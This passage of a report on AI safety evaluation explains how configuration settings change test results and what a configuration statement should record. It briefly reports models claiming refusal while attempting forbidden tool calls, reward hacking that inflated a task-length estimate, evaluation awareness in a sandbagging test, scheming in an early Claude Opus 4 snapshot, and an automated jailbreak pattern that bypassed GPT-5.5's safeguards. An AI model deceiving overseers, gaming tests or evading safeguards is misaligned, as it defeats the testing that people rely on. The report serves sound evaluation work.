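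A model can also refuse in words while doing what it says it won't do. When Cartagena and Teixeira used the tool-use ending, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them. The clinic's assistant could likewise tell a caller that it can't change another patient's booking when it already has. A tester who read only the chat replies would record a refusal, so the test also has to check the calendar and the log of tool calls.

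### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which nine government bodies from an international network tested agents together to learn which settings affect the results. Singapore AISI led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led those on cyberattack skills.

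In the agent tests on fraud and leaks, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The better model's pass rate was about 57% in its best language. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the best results had reached about 99%, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, which weakens the comparison. The agent tests also counted some technical failures as safety failures. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they or their tools malfunctioned.

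The cyberattack tests were closer to a controlled experiment because researchers varied one setting at a time. They ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The choice of challenges mattered most. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success. The full report identifies that model as Model E, but the summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F.

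These null results have a narrow scope. The researchers removed Bash and Python one at a time, but the two tools can do many of the same jobs, so an agent that lost one could usually use the other. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI warns that larger changes to the tools or prompts might have had more effect.

In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the Singapore and Korea institutes tested the same three models on the same 11 office scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model. Each institute built its own harness and test environment. The strongest model met every safety condition in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. It was both fully safe and fully correct in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up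 and harness, but did not isolate which differences caused it.

Korea's results for the weakest model also show that low capability can hide a safety problem. The testers could not assess 82% of its safety conditions because the model never reached the step where it might have leaked anything. With a better harness, it could have got further and had more chances to leak.

### Harness and token budget

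Researchers can also measure the effect of a harness by running the same model with and without it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One harness let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each of these harnesses lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points.

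A third harness lowered the average by 7.3 points. It split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the answers. Its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Much of the average drop probably came from how the harness rewrote the test. Most questions were multiple choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions could change scores by about 5 to 20 points. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the harness made the models' judgement worse, but they do show that a harness can change what a benchmark measures.

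Harnesses can matter more in tests of dangerous capabilities, because long attacks require an agent to remember what it has already tried. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run eventually exceeds that limit. Some harnesses use compaction, which keeps the parts of the history that the task still needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction, so a tester who left it out would underestimate the model.

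The token budget, which caps how much text an agent may process during a task, can also change the results. UK AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase brought a roughly similar gain, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. The person running the attack needed more money for tokens but no extra technical skill.

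This seems to conflict with the joint exercise, where doubling the budget had almost no effect. The age of the models probably explains much of the difference. UK AISI writes that many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, it has found that leading models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyber tests. An evaluator who chose a budget based on the 2025 exercise could now miss much of what a model can do.

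Larger token budgets also reveal abilities on shorter tasks. In UK AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The institute still caps budgets at 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons between models. It acknowledges that this cap and its simple harness understate what the models can do, but using both keeps the results comparable.

A larger token budget does not improve results on every task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that every model's score levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. According to the institute, extra budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. The clinic's assistant can check whether a booking went through, but it has no similar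 way to check its advice about fasting.

### Safeguards on and off

A test with safeguards on measures what reaches users, while a test with them off measures what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Neither result can replace the other. Suppose one model writes harmful answers to 40% of dangerous requests and its filter stops 99% of those answers. Another model writes harmful answers to 0.8% of dangerous requests and its filter stops half of them. Users of both systems would receive harmful answers to 0.4% of dangerous requests. If an attacker got around the filters, the rate would rise to 40% for the first system but only 0.8% for the second.

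In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the safety research organisation FAR.AI argue that AI companies should report results from before and after they apply safety measures. They found that most companies they reviewed published only one or the other. These measures include refusal training as well as filters, so the "before" test may require a version of the model that the company never releases.

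They illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. They estimated capability with chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
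| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would look equally risky if judged only by their capability scores, while the compliance figures alone would group o1 with the two less knowledgeable models. But Bowen and colleagues did not have access to the models without their safety measures, so the chemistry score is only a stand-in for testing them that way. Mild questions might not reveal everything a model could do for someone who had removed its refusal training.

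Cartagena and Teixeira ran a more direct comparison by testing the same models with and without a software safeguard. The safeguard blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the basic prompt, it reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. With the tool-use ending, the reduction reached 34 points. But the study detected no clear change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though it could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 points.

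Results with safeguards on also depend on how hard testers try to get past them. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically throughout a conversation. A test with simpler prompts could have made the same safeguards look much stronger.

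The clinic could run the same conversations with the output filter on and off, using a copy of its system with no real patients. This would show how often the model writes treatment advice and how much of it the filter catches. The clinic could not switch off the provider's safeguards, so even with the filter off, it would be testing a partly protected model.

### The largest effects by layer

The table covers the layers that deployers usually change, as well as the layers of the serving stack and the model. Its figures are the largest well-supported effects, so typical effects are smaller. Because the figures come from different tests, they cannot be used to rank the layers.

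| Layer | Who controls it | How often it changes | Largest well-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, or whoever fine-tunes the model | With each release or training run | Cao and colleagues: harmless fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to as much as 84% |
| Serving stack | The provider or host | At any time, sometimes without notice | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*: a 2-bit cache cut Gemma 2 9B's refusals from 72.8% to 13.4% |
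| Sampling settings | The developer, where the provider allows it | As often as every request | Larsen: at temperature 1.0, repeated answers received different safety labels for up to 24% of harmful requests |
| System prompt | The developer | Whenever someone edits it | Cartagena and Teixeira: GPT-5.2's safe runs ranged from 16% to 73% |
| Retrieval source | Anyone who can add or edit documents | Daily or continuously | Indira Saravanan and Fraser: documents containing the answer raised Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers to harmful questions from 15.9% to 82.9% |
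| Tools | The developer and the tools' suppliers | When someone adds or updates a tool | Rodríguez and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 94.1% in chat to 9.6% with tools and an instruction to act |
| Harness | The developer | With each software update | Singapore AISI: one model was fully safe in 57% of runs in one institute's set-up and 35% in another's |
| Token budget | The developer or user | As often as every task | UK AISI: ten times the budget improved cyberattack performance by up to 59% |
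| Safeguards | The provider and the developer | When either retrains or adjusts them | Cartagena and Teixeira: blocking software cut leaks of personal data by up to 34 points |

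## What a configuration statement should contain

A configuration statement should let someone with the right access rebuild the tested system. It should also let people who rely on a running system tell whether it is the one the testers examined. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sets a useful standard of precision for models, which is that the identifying details must be sufficient "to determine whether a given model is the one described". "GPT-5.2 with a safety prompt" would fail this standard because many different prompts fit that description.

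Testers can't always find out a value, especially when another company runs the model. They should write "unknown" for any value they can't find out, because a blank could also mean that the value doesn't apply or that nobody thought to check.

### Weights and host

When a tester has the weight files, the best identifier is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A 4-bit copy of a model therefore has a different hash from the 16-bit original, even if people use the same name for both. For a fine-tuned model, the tester should hash the finished weights rather than only name the base model and training data, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in safety.

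A hosted model's weights stay with the provider, so the tester has to rely on the dated snapshot name and the provider's promise not to change that snapshot. An alias is too vague to identify the weights, but if the provider offers nothing else, the tester can record the test dates and any model name the API returned with each reply.

The statement should also name the host and the access route, such as the developer's own API, a cloud company's service or a consumer app. Some providers, including Anthropic, handle blocked requests differently depending on the route, so the tester should record whether the option to switch blocked requests to another model was on.

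Testers who run a model on their own hardware can also state the serving software and its version, the numerical precision, the chips and the chat template. Their setup can introduce faults. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was behind the joint testing exercise, published its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026. The guidance warns that compression, software bugs and a wrong chat template can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from average scores. It recommends a small trial run to see whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores. This check takes little effort and is worth recording in the statement, particularly for tests of dangerous capabilities.

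### Prompt, tools and documents

A configuration statement should include the full text of the system prompt, because a difference of a few sentences can change the result. Many harnesses assemble the prompt for each conversation, adding the date, the user's name or a summary of earlier chats. For these, the tester has to record the template and the rule for filling it in. A consumer app may also add a prompt that the tester can't see, and the statement should list that prompt as unknown.

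A tool's definition is its name, a description and the details the model has to supply. The model receives all of this as text, so the statement should reproduce it word for word. But the definition doesn't show how much the tool can do. The clinic's write-calendar tool might run under an account that can change every booking, or under one that can change only the booking of a patient who has passed the date-of-birth check. The definition would be the same either way, but a mistake could do far more damage with the broader account. The statement should therefore list each tool's permissions and any actions a person must approve. It should also specify whether the test used the live service or a copy.

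For a fixed document store, the tester can record the date, the number of documents and a hash of the whole collection. The statement should also include the search settings, because retrieval software usually cuts documents into passages and passes on only the few that best match the question. Changing the length or number of passages can therefore yield different text from the same documents. A tester can't hash the live web, so the best substitute is to name the search service and any restrictions on it, and to save a copy of every page the system retrieved during the test.

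### Settings, budgets and attempts

A configuration statement should give sampling settings as numbers rather than as "default", because hosts can set different defaults for the same model and change them later. The international network advises evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens). The statement should also specify the reasoning effort if the model offers that setting.

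In its playbook, OpenAI recommends reporting the budget as turns, tokens, attempts and retries, elapsed time and cost. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, where this applies. If every attempt costs the same and is equally likely to work, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An attack that costs $2 to try and works 5% of the time costs $40 per success on average. That is little to someone planning a serious crime, though a reader who saw only the 5% might think the system fairly safe. When performance is still improving at the largest budget, OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound.

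A configuration statement should also list the configurations that testers tried and rejected. Suppose a developer tests 20 system prompts on 100 harmful requests each, and the model's true refusal rate is 50% with every prompt. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 59% by chance alone. If the developer published only the winning prompt and its score, the statement would describe the configuration accurately but overstate its safety.

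To prevent this, the international network recommends splitting the test items into separate sets. Evaluators look at two to five items by hand, adjust their settings on roughly 70–80% of the items, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they did not see during tuning. They also log each change, the reason for it, and its effect.

### Harness, scoring, safeguards and dates

For code, a commit hash is precise enough. This is the identifier that the version-control software Git gives to each saved state of a program. The statement needs one hash for the product's harness and another for the code that runs the test, along with the versions of any outside libraries.

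Changes to the test code can matter as much as changes to the product. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need. When it added tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. OpenAI cites this as an example of why a standard set-up is useful, because readers can be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the models.

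The statement should include the scoring rule, even though it isn't part of the system, because readers can't interpret the result without it. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate for the same configuration fell to about 6 hours. If another model did the scoring, the statement should also give that model's version and prompt, as recommended in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from ISED, Canada's innovation department.

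"Safeguards on" is too vague for a system with several filters, so testers should record each filter's version, what text or actions it checks, how sensitive it is and what happens when it blocks something. They should also keep each filter's log with the results. If they tried to get past the safeguards, the statement should summarise their methods and how long they spent.

Finally, the statement should include the first and last dates of testing. For a hosted model, these dates are often the only clue to what the provider did not disclose. A provider with good records could use them to look up which build of its serving software and which version of its classifiers were running during testing.

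### Exclusions, assumptions and limits on use

A complete list of settings can still mislead readers who don't know what was outside the test. Common Criteria solves this with a boundary around what was evaluated and a list of assumptions about the operational environment. A configuration statement for an AI evaluation can include both.

Exclusions are parts of the product, or ways of using it, that the testers left out. Listing an exclusion is most useful when a customer might expect the test to cover it. If the clinic's test left out hostile users, for example, that would be important for patients and managers to know. There would be no point in listing image generation, since the assistant has no such feature.

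Assumptions are conditions outside the test that must hold for the result to apply. Each should be specific enough for someone to check. "Staff handle documents responsibly" is too loose, but an administrator can check "Only two named accounts can edit the document store" against the access list. As in Common Criteria, a tester should reject assumptions that remove the danger the system is supposed to handle.

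Limits on use state which people, tasks and claims the result applies to. ISED points out that some evaluations represent typical users, and others represent specialists or criminals who will ask the same question in hundreds of ways. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

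A model's awareness that it is being tested can also limit what an evaluation shows. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was testing it.

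### The clinic's statement

Here is a statement for the clinic's appointment assistant. All names, numbers and hashes are fictional, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Configuration statement 1.0, 15 June 2026 |
| System | Appointment assistant, build 1.4.2, website chat only |
| Result | No harmful actions in 300 conversations; 95% upper limit of about 1% for conversations like these |
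| Harmful action | Changing or revealing another patient's booking, messaging the wrong person, or giving advice on treatment |
| Weights | Snapshot "example-model-2026-02-10"; no fine-tuning |
| Host and route | Developer's own API; switching to other models off; hardware, precision and serving software unknown |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text in Annex A; SHA-256 7c1e…90b4 |
| Tools | Read calendar, write calendar, send message; definitions in Annex B |
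| Tool permissions | Access to all bookings and all patients' contact details; no human approval; only the system prompt requires the date-of-birth check |
| Retrieval source | 64 documents as of 8 June 2026; hash e05b…1f7d; four passages per question, up to 300 words each |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95, sent with every request |
| Reasoning effort | Not available for this snapshot |
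| Budget | At most 800 tokens per reply, 10 model calls per patient message and 20 patient messages per conversation |
| Attempts | 300 different conversations, one run each; harness retries a failed tool call up to twice |
| Harness | Commit a41f9d2; test code, commit 08c3be7 |
| Output filter | Version 3, sensitivity 0.80; checks text to patients, not calendar entries; no log kept |
| Provider's safeguards | On; types and versions unknown |
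| Test dates | 8–12 June 2026 |
| Test environment | Copies of the calendar and message service, with 200 fictional patients |
| Tester and scoring | One contractor, paid by the clinic, read every reply and compared the calendar and message log with the expected changes |
| Earlier configurations | Prompt versions 1–11, tried on 40 other conversations |
| Exclusions | Hostile users; languages other than English; the model's behaviour without the filter |
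| Assumptions | Only two trained members of staff can edit the documents; the live calendar works like the test copy; the provider leaves the snapshot unchanged; a nurse answers referred questions within one working day |
| Limits on use | Evidence about cooperative adults who make ordinary booking requests; no evidence about attackers or about other clinics' versions |

The entries on permissions and on the filter are the most useful to a critical reader. They show that only the model following its prompt prevents a caller from accessing every booking in the clinic, and that the zero in the result may be partly due to a filter whose record nobody kept. The clinic could have learned both by filling in the form, without running more tests.

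Preparing the statement takes modest effort for a system this small. The harness already holds the prompt, tool definitions, settings and commit hash, so a short script could fill in those entries each time the clinic runs a test. A person has to write the exclusions, assumptions and limits, which take more thought.

### What existing guidance covers

No single published document covers all of these fields. The United States has come closest to an official standard for reporting benchmark results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is probably still the current text, because the international network was still citing it in July and a list of updates from NIST in early December shows no final version.

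The NIST draft includes practices for documenting test settings, sharing details of the evaluation and qualifying the claims based on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices but objects that the draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, want repetition to be a basic requirement. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones in each run. A developer can block or fix tasks that always fail, but unpredictable failures are much harder to address. Requiring repetition seems right for safety results, and the extra runs are worthwhile for any test that will support a decision to release.

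*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It followed consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The table compares the standard's summary checklist with three of the other documents. "No" means a document does not name the field.

| Field | International network | ISED | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues |
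|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version | Version | Model, with no mention of version | Exact version |
| Host and serving details | Yes | No | No | No |
| System prompt | Prompt templates | Yes | As part of the harness | No |
| Tools | No | No | Yes | No |
| Retrieval source | No | No | No | No |
| Temperature and similar settings | Yes | Temperature | No | No |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | No | Yes | No |
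| Budget and attempts | Number of trials | Single or repeated attempts | Yes, in detail | Number of runs |
| Harness | Version of the test code | No | Yes, with no mention of version | No |
| Safeguards | On or off, with reasons | No | Yes | Those active in the test |
| Test dates | Timestamps in the log data | No | No | No |
| Scope and limits | Excluded aspects of what the test measures | Contexts of use and limitations | How closely the test matches the claim | Relevant threat |

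Some of the gaps are smaller than they look because general items partly cover them. ISED asks evaluators to report any setting that could affect the results, which in principle covers every row. McCaslin and colleagues include a general item for elicitation techniques, where a careful evaluator would report prompts and tools. But general items help only evaluators who already know which settings matter.

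All four documents cover the model, and three cover safeguards. None names the retrieval source, even though it can change daily, and few mention test dates. This is probably because most of this guidance grew out of benchmark tests of models, in which the evaluator supplies all the text and the system retrieves none.

The international network's guidance explicitly leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and propensity, and refers readers elsewhere for some of them. The clinic's assistant is an agent, and its test was mainly about propensity, so the guidance applies to that test only by analogy. OpenAI covers agents and safeguards but not propensity.

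Amironesei and Dunietz offer a detailed template, with optional entries for a model's cryptographic signature, the earlier models it derives from and the conditions under which outside testers had access. But its scope is limited to the model's architecture and weights, which excludes even the filters that developers usually ship with a model. They explain in the draft that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and that NIST has found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components without including all of them. The difficulty is real, but the limit means that an organisation could follow the template completely and never mention its system prompt.

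The draft is a first step towards an international standard, which NIST plans to submit through the US committee that works with ISO and IEC. CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, has moved on to other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on studies of uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Comments on that draft are open until February 2027.

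ISED expects more evaluators to use report templates and links to one from CAISI. It warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or hold back better methods. A short list of required fields with room for additions would avoid most of that risk, since fields such as the test date and prompt text are hard to game.

### What companies have disclosed

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that AI companies' reports on new models disclosed dangerous-capability tests inconsistently and frequently left out basic details of method. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a public benchmark on laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. OpenAI reasonably wanted a harder and more realistic test. But Gringras found that changing the format can itself change scores, so a reader who compared o3's score with published results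 for the original benchmark could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The paper also describes why such gaps persist. Companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from several internal teams and outside testers. A fixed list of fields would probably help more than urging people to be thorough, because people in a hurry tend to fill in the form they are given.

A more serious problem arises when the tested version is not the one people can use. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model and tuned them to particular benchmarks, and they worry that something similar could happen with safety results.

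The best-known case concerns Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. That score was near the top of the ranking, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

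Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name, but many readers missed this because the headline claim was about "Llama 4 Maverick". The identifier therefore has to appear wherever the result is reported. Putting it in a footnote or an annex does little good if everyone quotes the score under the product's name.

The mismatch can also make a released model look worse than it is. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic released a later version instead and reported that it behaved much better. Anthropic also published Apollo's finding and stated that it applied to the early snapshot, as a configuration statement should. However, the evidence that the released version had improved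 came mainly from Anthropic rather than an outside evaluator.

Testing early versions is often unavoidable, since outside testers need time and developers keep training until shortly before release. It is also useful, because a developer can still fix the problems testers find. The statement can give separate identifiers for the tested and released versions, then list the differences between them and any tests repeated on the released version. McCaslin and colleagues include a related item in their checklist, which is how long a company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. If a company allowed only two days, it is unlikely that many tests were repeated.

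### Withholding details

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a configuration secret. Publishing a filter rule helps attackers write requests that avoid it, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak can show others how to repeat it. ISED recommends keeping such methods out of public reports, along with test questions about weapons or cyberattacks. System prompts and serving software can be trade secrets, since a competitor could copy months of work from them.

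Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer or more capable in general. Publishing only some of the questions may not help much, because developers can use them to generate similar ones for training. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to hold back a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially.

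However, these arguments apply to only a few fields. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the test dates, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort or that a filter was on. A company can protect trade secrets in its serving software and still publish an arbitrary build number, which would show customers when the software had changed without revealing how it works. A company that publishes only a model name for security reasons is withholding far more than security requires.

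An evaluator can disclose different amounts of detail about sensitive fields to different readers. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix a flaw. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Splitting reports this way has a risk. Common Criteria does it too, and the reasons for dismissing some known flaws stayed in the confidential part. The third party should therefore state which fields it checked and whether it found anything misrepresented in the public version.

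Hashes can link the public and confidential versions. The clinic can publish the hash of its system prompt and show the text only to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and confirms that it matches. If the clinic had substituted a stricter prompt after the test, the hashes would differ.

A plain hash doesn't hide a value that people can guess. If the clinic published the hash of its filter's sensitivity, anyone could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and find the match within 101 attempts. The usual remedy is to append a long random number to the value before hashing and reveal that number only to the auditor. This also makes sense for a system prompt, because users sometimes get a chatbot to output its prompt, and a plain hash would let them confirm that they had the exact text.

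The clinic can also use hashes, arranged in a structure called a Merkle tree, to reveal one document while keeping the rest of its store private. Suppose the store held only four documents, A to D. The clinic hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. It hashes those two results into a single root hash, which it publishes. If a patient later complains about advice that came from document C, the clinic can give an investigator document C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The investigator can recompute the root from these and confirm that C was in the tested store, without reading the other three documents.

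A hash can show that two files are the same, but it doesn't help an outsider understand either of them. To judge whether its own prompt was similar enough for the result to be relevant, a second clinic would need the text of the first clinic's prompt, or at least a description from someone who had read it. The first clinic also has to keep the originals. If it overwrites the June version of a preparation sheet and saves only the hash, nobody will be able to tell what the tested assistant was reading.

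## How far a result extends beyond the configuration tested

The clinic's configuration statement covers one build of its assistant, on website chat, with a particular set of 64 documents. If the result applies only to that configuration, a neighbouring clinic with a different system prompt learns little from it. Treating the result as evidence that "the assistant is safe" extends it to versions that nobody has tested. Most evaluation results raise the same dilemma. A claim limited to the tested configuration is sound but matches few deployments, and the broader claim that would help many more people often rests on evidence from a single configuration.

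### Narrow claims and broad claims

The best argument for narrow claims is that nobody can reliably predict how a change of settings will affect a given model. Gringras concluded from the harness experiments that safety requires testing in each configuration. The harness that split questions into parts lowered DeepSeek V3.2's overall safety score by 15.1 points but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.8, so a developer could not have predicted one model's result from the other's. Many individual results can also change while the average stays stable. On a set of factual questions, the same harness changed whether 30.9% of answers counted as correct, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

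Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, such as with and without retrieved documents (*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, 2026). The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family explained 8%. On those figures, a safety claim that names only the model omits the more important factor. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because two of the conditions supplied notes written by clinicians who knew the correct answer, and no hospital could supply such notes for real patients.

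The argument for broad claims is that people need to make decisions about configurations that haven't been tested. A company with forty versions of an assistant is unlikely to pay for forty full evaluations, and a regulator may have to judge a model before most of its uses exist. If a result applies only to the exact configuration tested, people will probably ignore that limit, much as administrators ignore the certified settings of a firewall.

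Many differences between configurations are also small. In Gringras's study, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on agent leaderboards, the tendency of particular models to do better in particular harnesses accounted for 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation.

These figures are consistent with the case for narrow claims, because a share of variance is an average over everything in a study. The harness explained little of the variance overall, but it still lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on one benchmark by almost 17 points. A researcher studying models in general can often ignore an effect like that, but it matters to a company about to deploy Opus in that harness. Safety decisions usually concern a particular system, so the narrow claim seems the right default.

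An evaluator can report the result for the tested configuration and, separately, a less certain estimate for a wider group of configurations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for test questions, between a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

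### Matching the set-up to the claim

Before extending a result to other configurations, an evaluator has to decide which settings are part of the system being evaluated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its version and parameters, from its operational context, which includes the access route, temperature, tools and budget. Where the evaluator draws that line should depend on the claim. When the claim is about what a model can do, the tester may change the system prompt freely, because the prompt is a means of eliciting the ability. But the prompt is part of the system when the claim is about a specific product, such as a clinic's AI assistant.

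The three types of claim in OpenAI's playbook each need a different set-up. A claim about capability under strong elicitation needs the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably put together. Testing this claim in the clinic's production set-up would be misleading, because the prompt there limits the assistant to bookings and replies stop at 800 tokens. The assistant would almost certainly fail to produce working malware, even if the model could do so in another set-up.

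A single genuine success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task for anyone able to reproduce the set-up, but a failure doesn't show that it would fail in other set-ups. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it.

A controlled comparison tests whether one system outperforms another, so the conditions have to be the same for both but need not resemble production. OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand. Matching the named settings does not ensure that the conditions are the same. Li and colleagues, who had shown that ordinary choices could produce any ranking of three models, also ran one model with the same nominal settings through three popular evaluation packages. Its scores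 on a truthfulness benchmark differed by up to 21.7 points because each package scored a different kind of answer. Comparing two models using scores from different packages could therefore easily identify the wrong one as better.

To support a claim that safeguards are robust, an evaluation must test the same safeguards users will have in production, against an attacker who behaves very differently from an ordinary user. OpenAI wants the attacker's skill and budget to match the threat, because an unrealistic budget can exaggerate the danger and a weak attack can hide it. A good result applies only to attackers no stronger than the testers.

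The clinic's own question, about propensity, falls outside these three types, but the production set-up is the natural choice for it.

### What 300 clean conversations establish

Suppose the assistant takes a harmful action in a proportion *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in 300 of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

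(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

That is the source of the "about 1%" in the clinic's statement.

Now suppose the clinic also offers the assistant by text message, with a shorter prompt, and 30% of conversations arrive that way. The tester examined only the website version, which handles the other 70%. Without evidence about the text version, its failure rate could be anything up to 100%, so the upper limit for the whole service is:

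0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307, or 30.7%

Nobody expects every text conversation to go wrong, but a lower failure rate has to come from data or an assumption, and the clinic should write down any assumption it makes. If its managers assume that the text version fails in at most 10% of conversations, the limit becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.7%.

More testing of the website version would barely lower the overall limit. Even 3,000 clean conversations there would only bring it down to about 30.1%, while 30 clean conversations with the text version would bring it down to about 4%, even after allowing for the combination of two uncertain limits.

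If the tester had instead sampled the original 300 conversations at random from all the assistant's traffic, about 210 would have come from the website and 90 from text messages. With no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% for the whole service, but about 1.4% for the website alone and 3.3% for text messages alone. A claim about the overall rate can therefore be broader without needing more conversations, as long as the sample comes from everything the claim covers.

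### Testing a presumed worst case

Another way to widen a claim is to test the configuration that seems most dangerous. If it passes, the safer ones should pass too.

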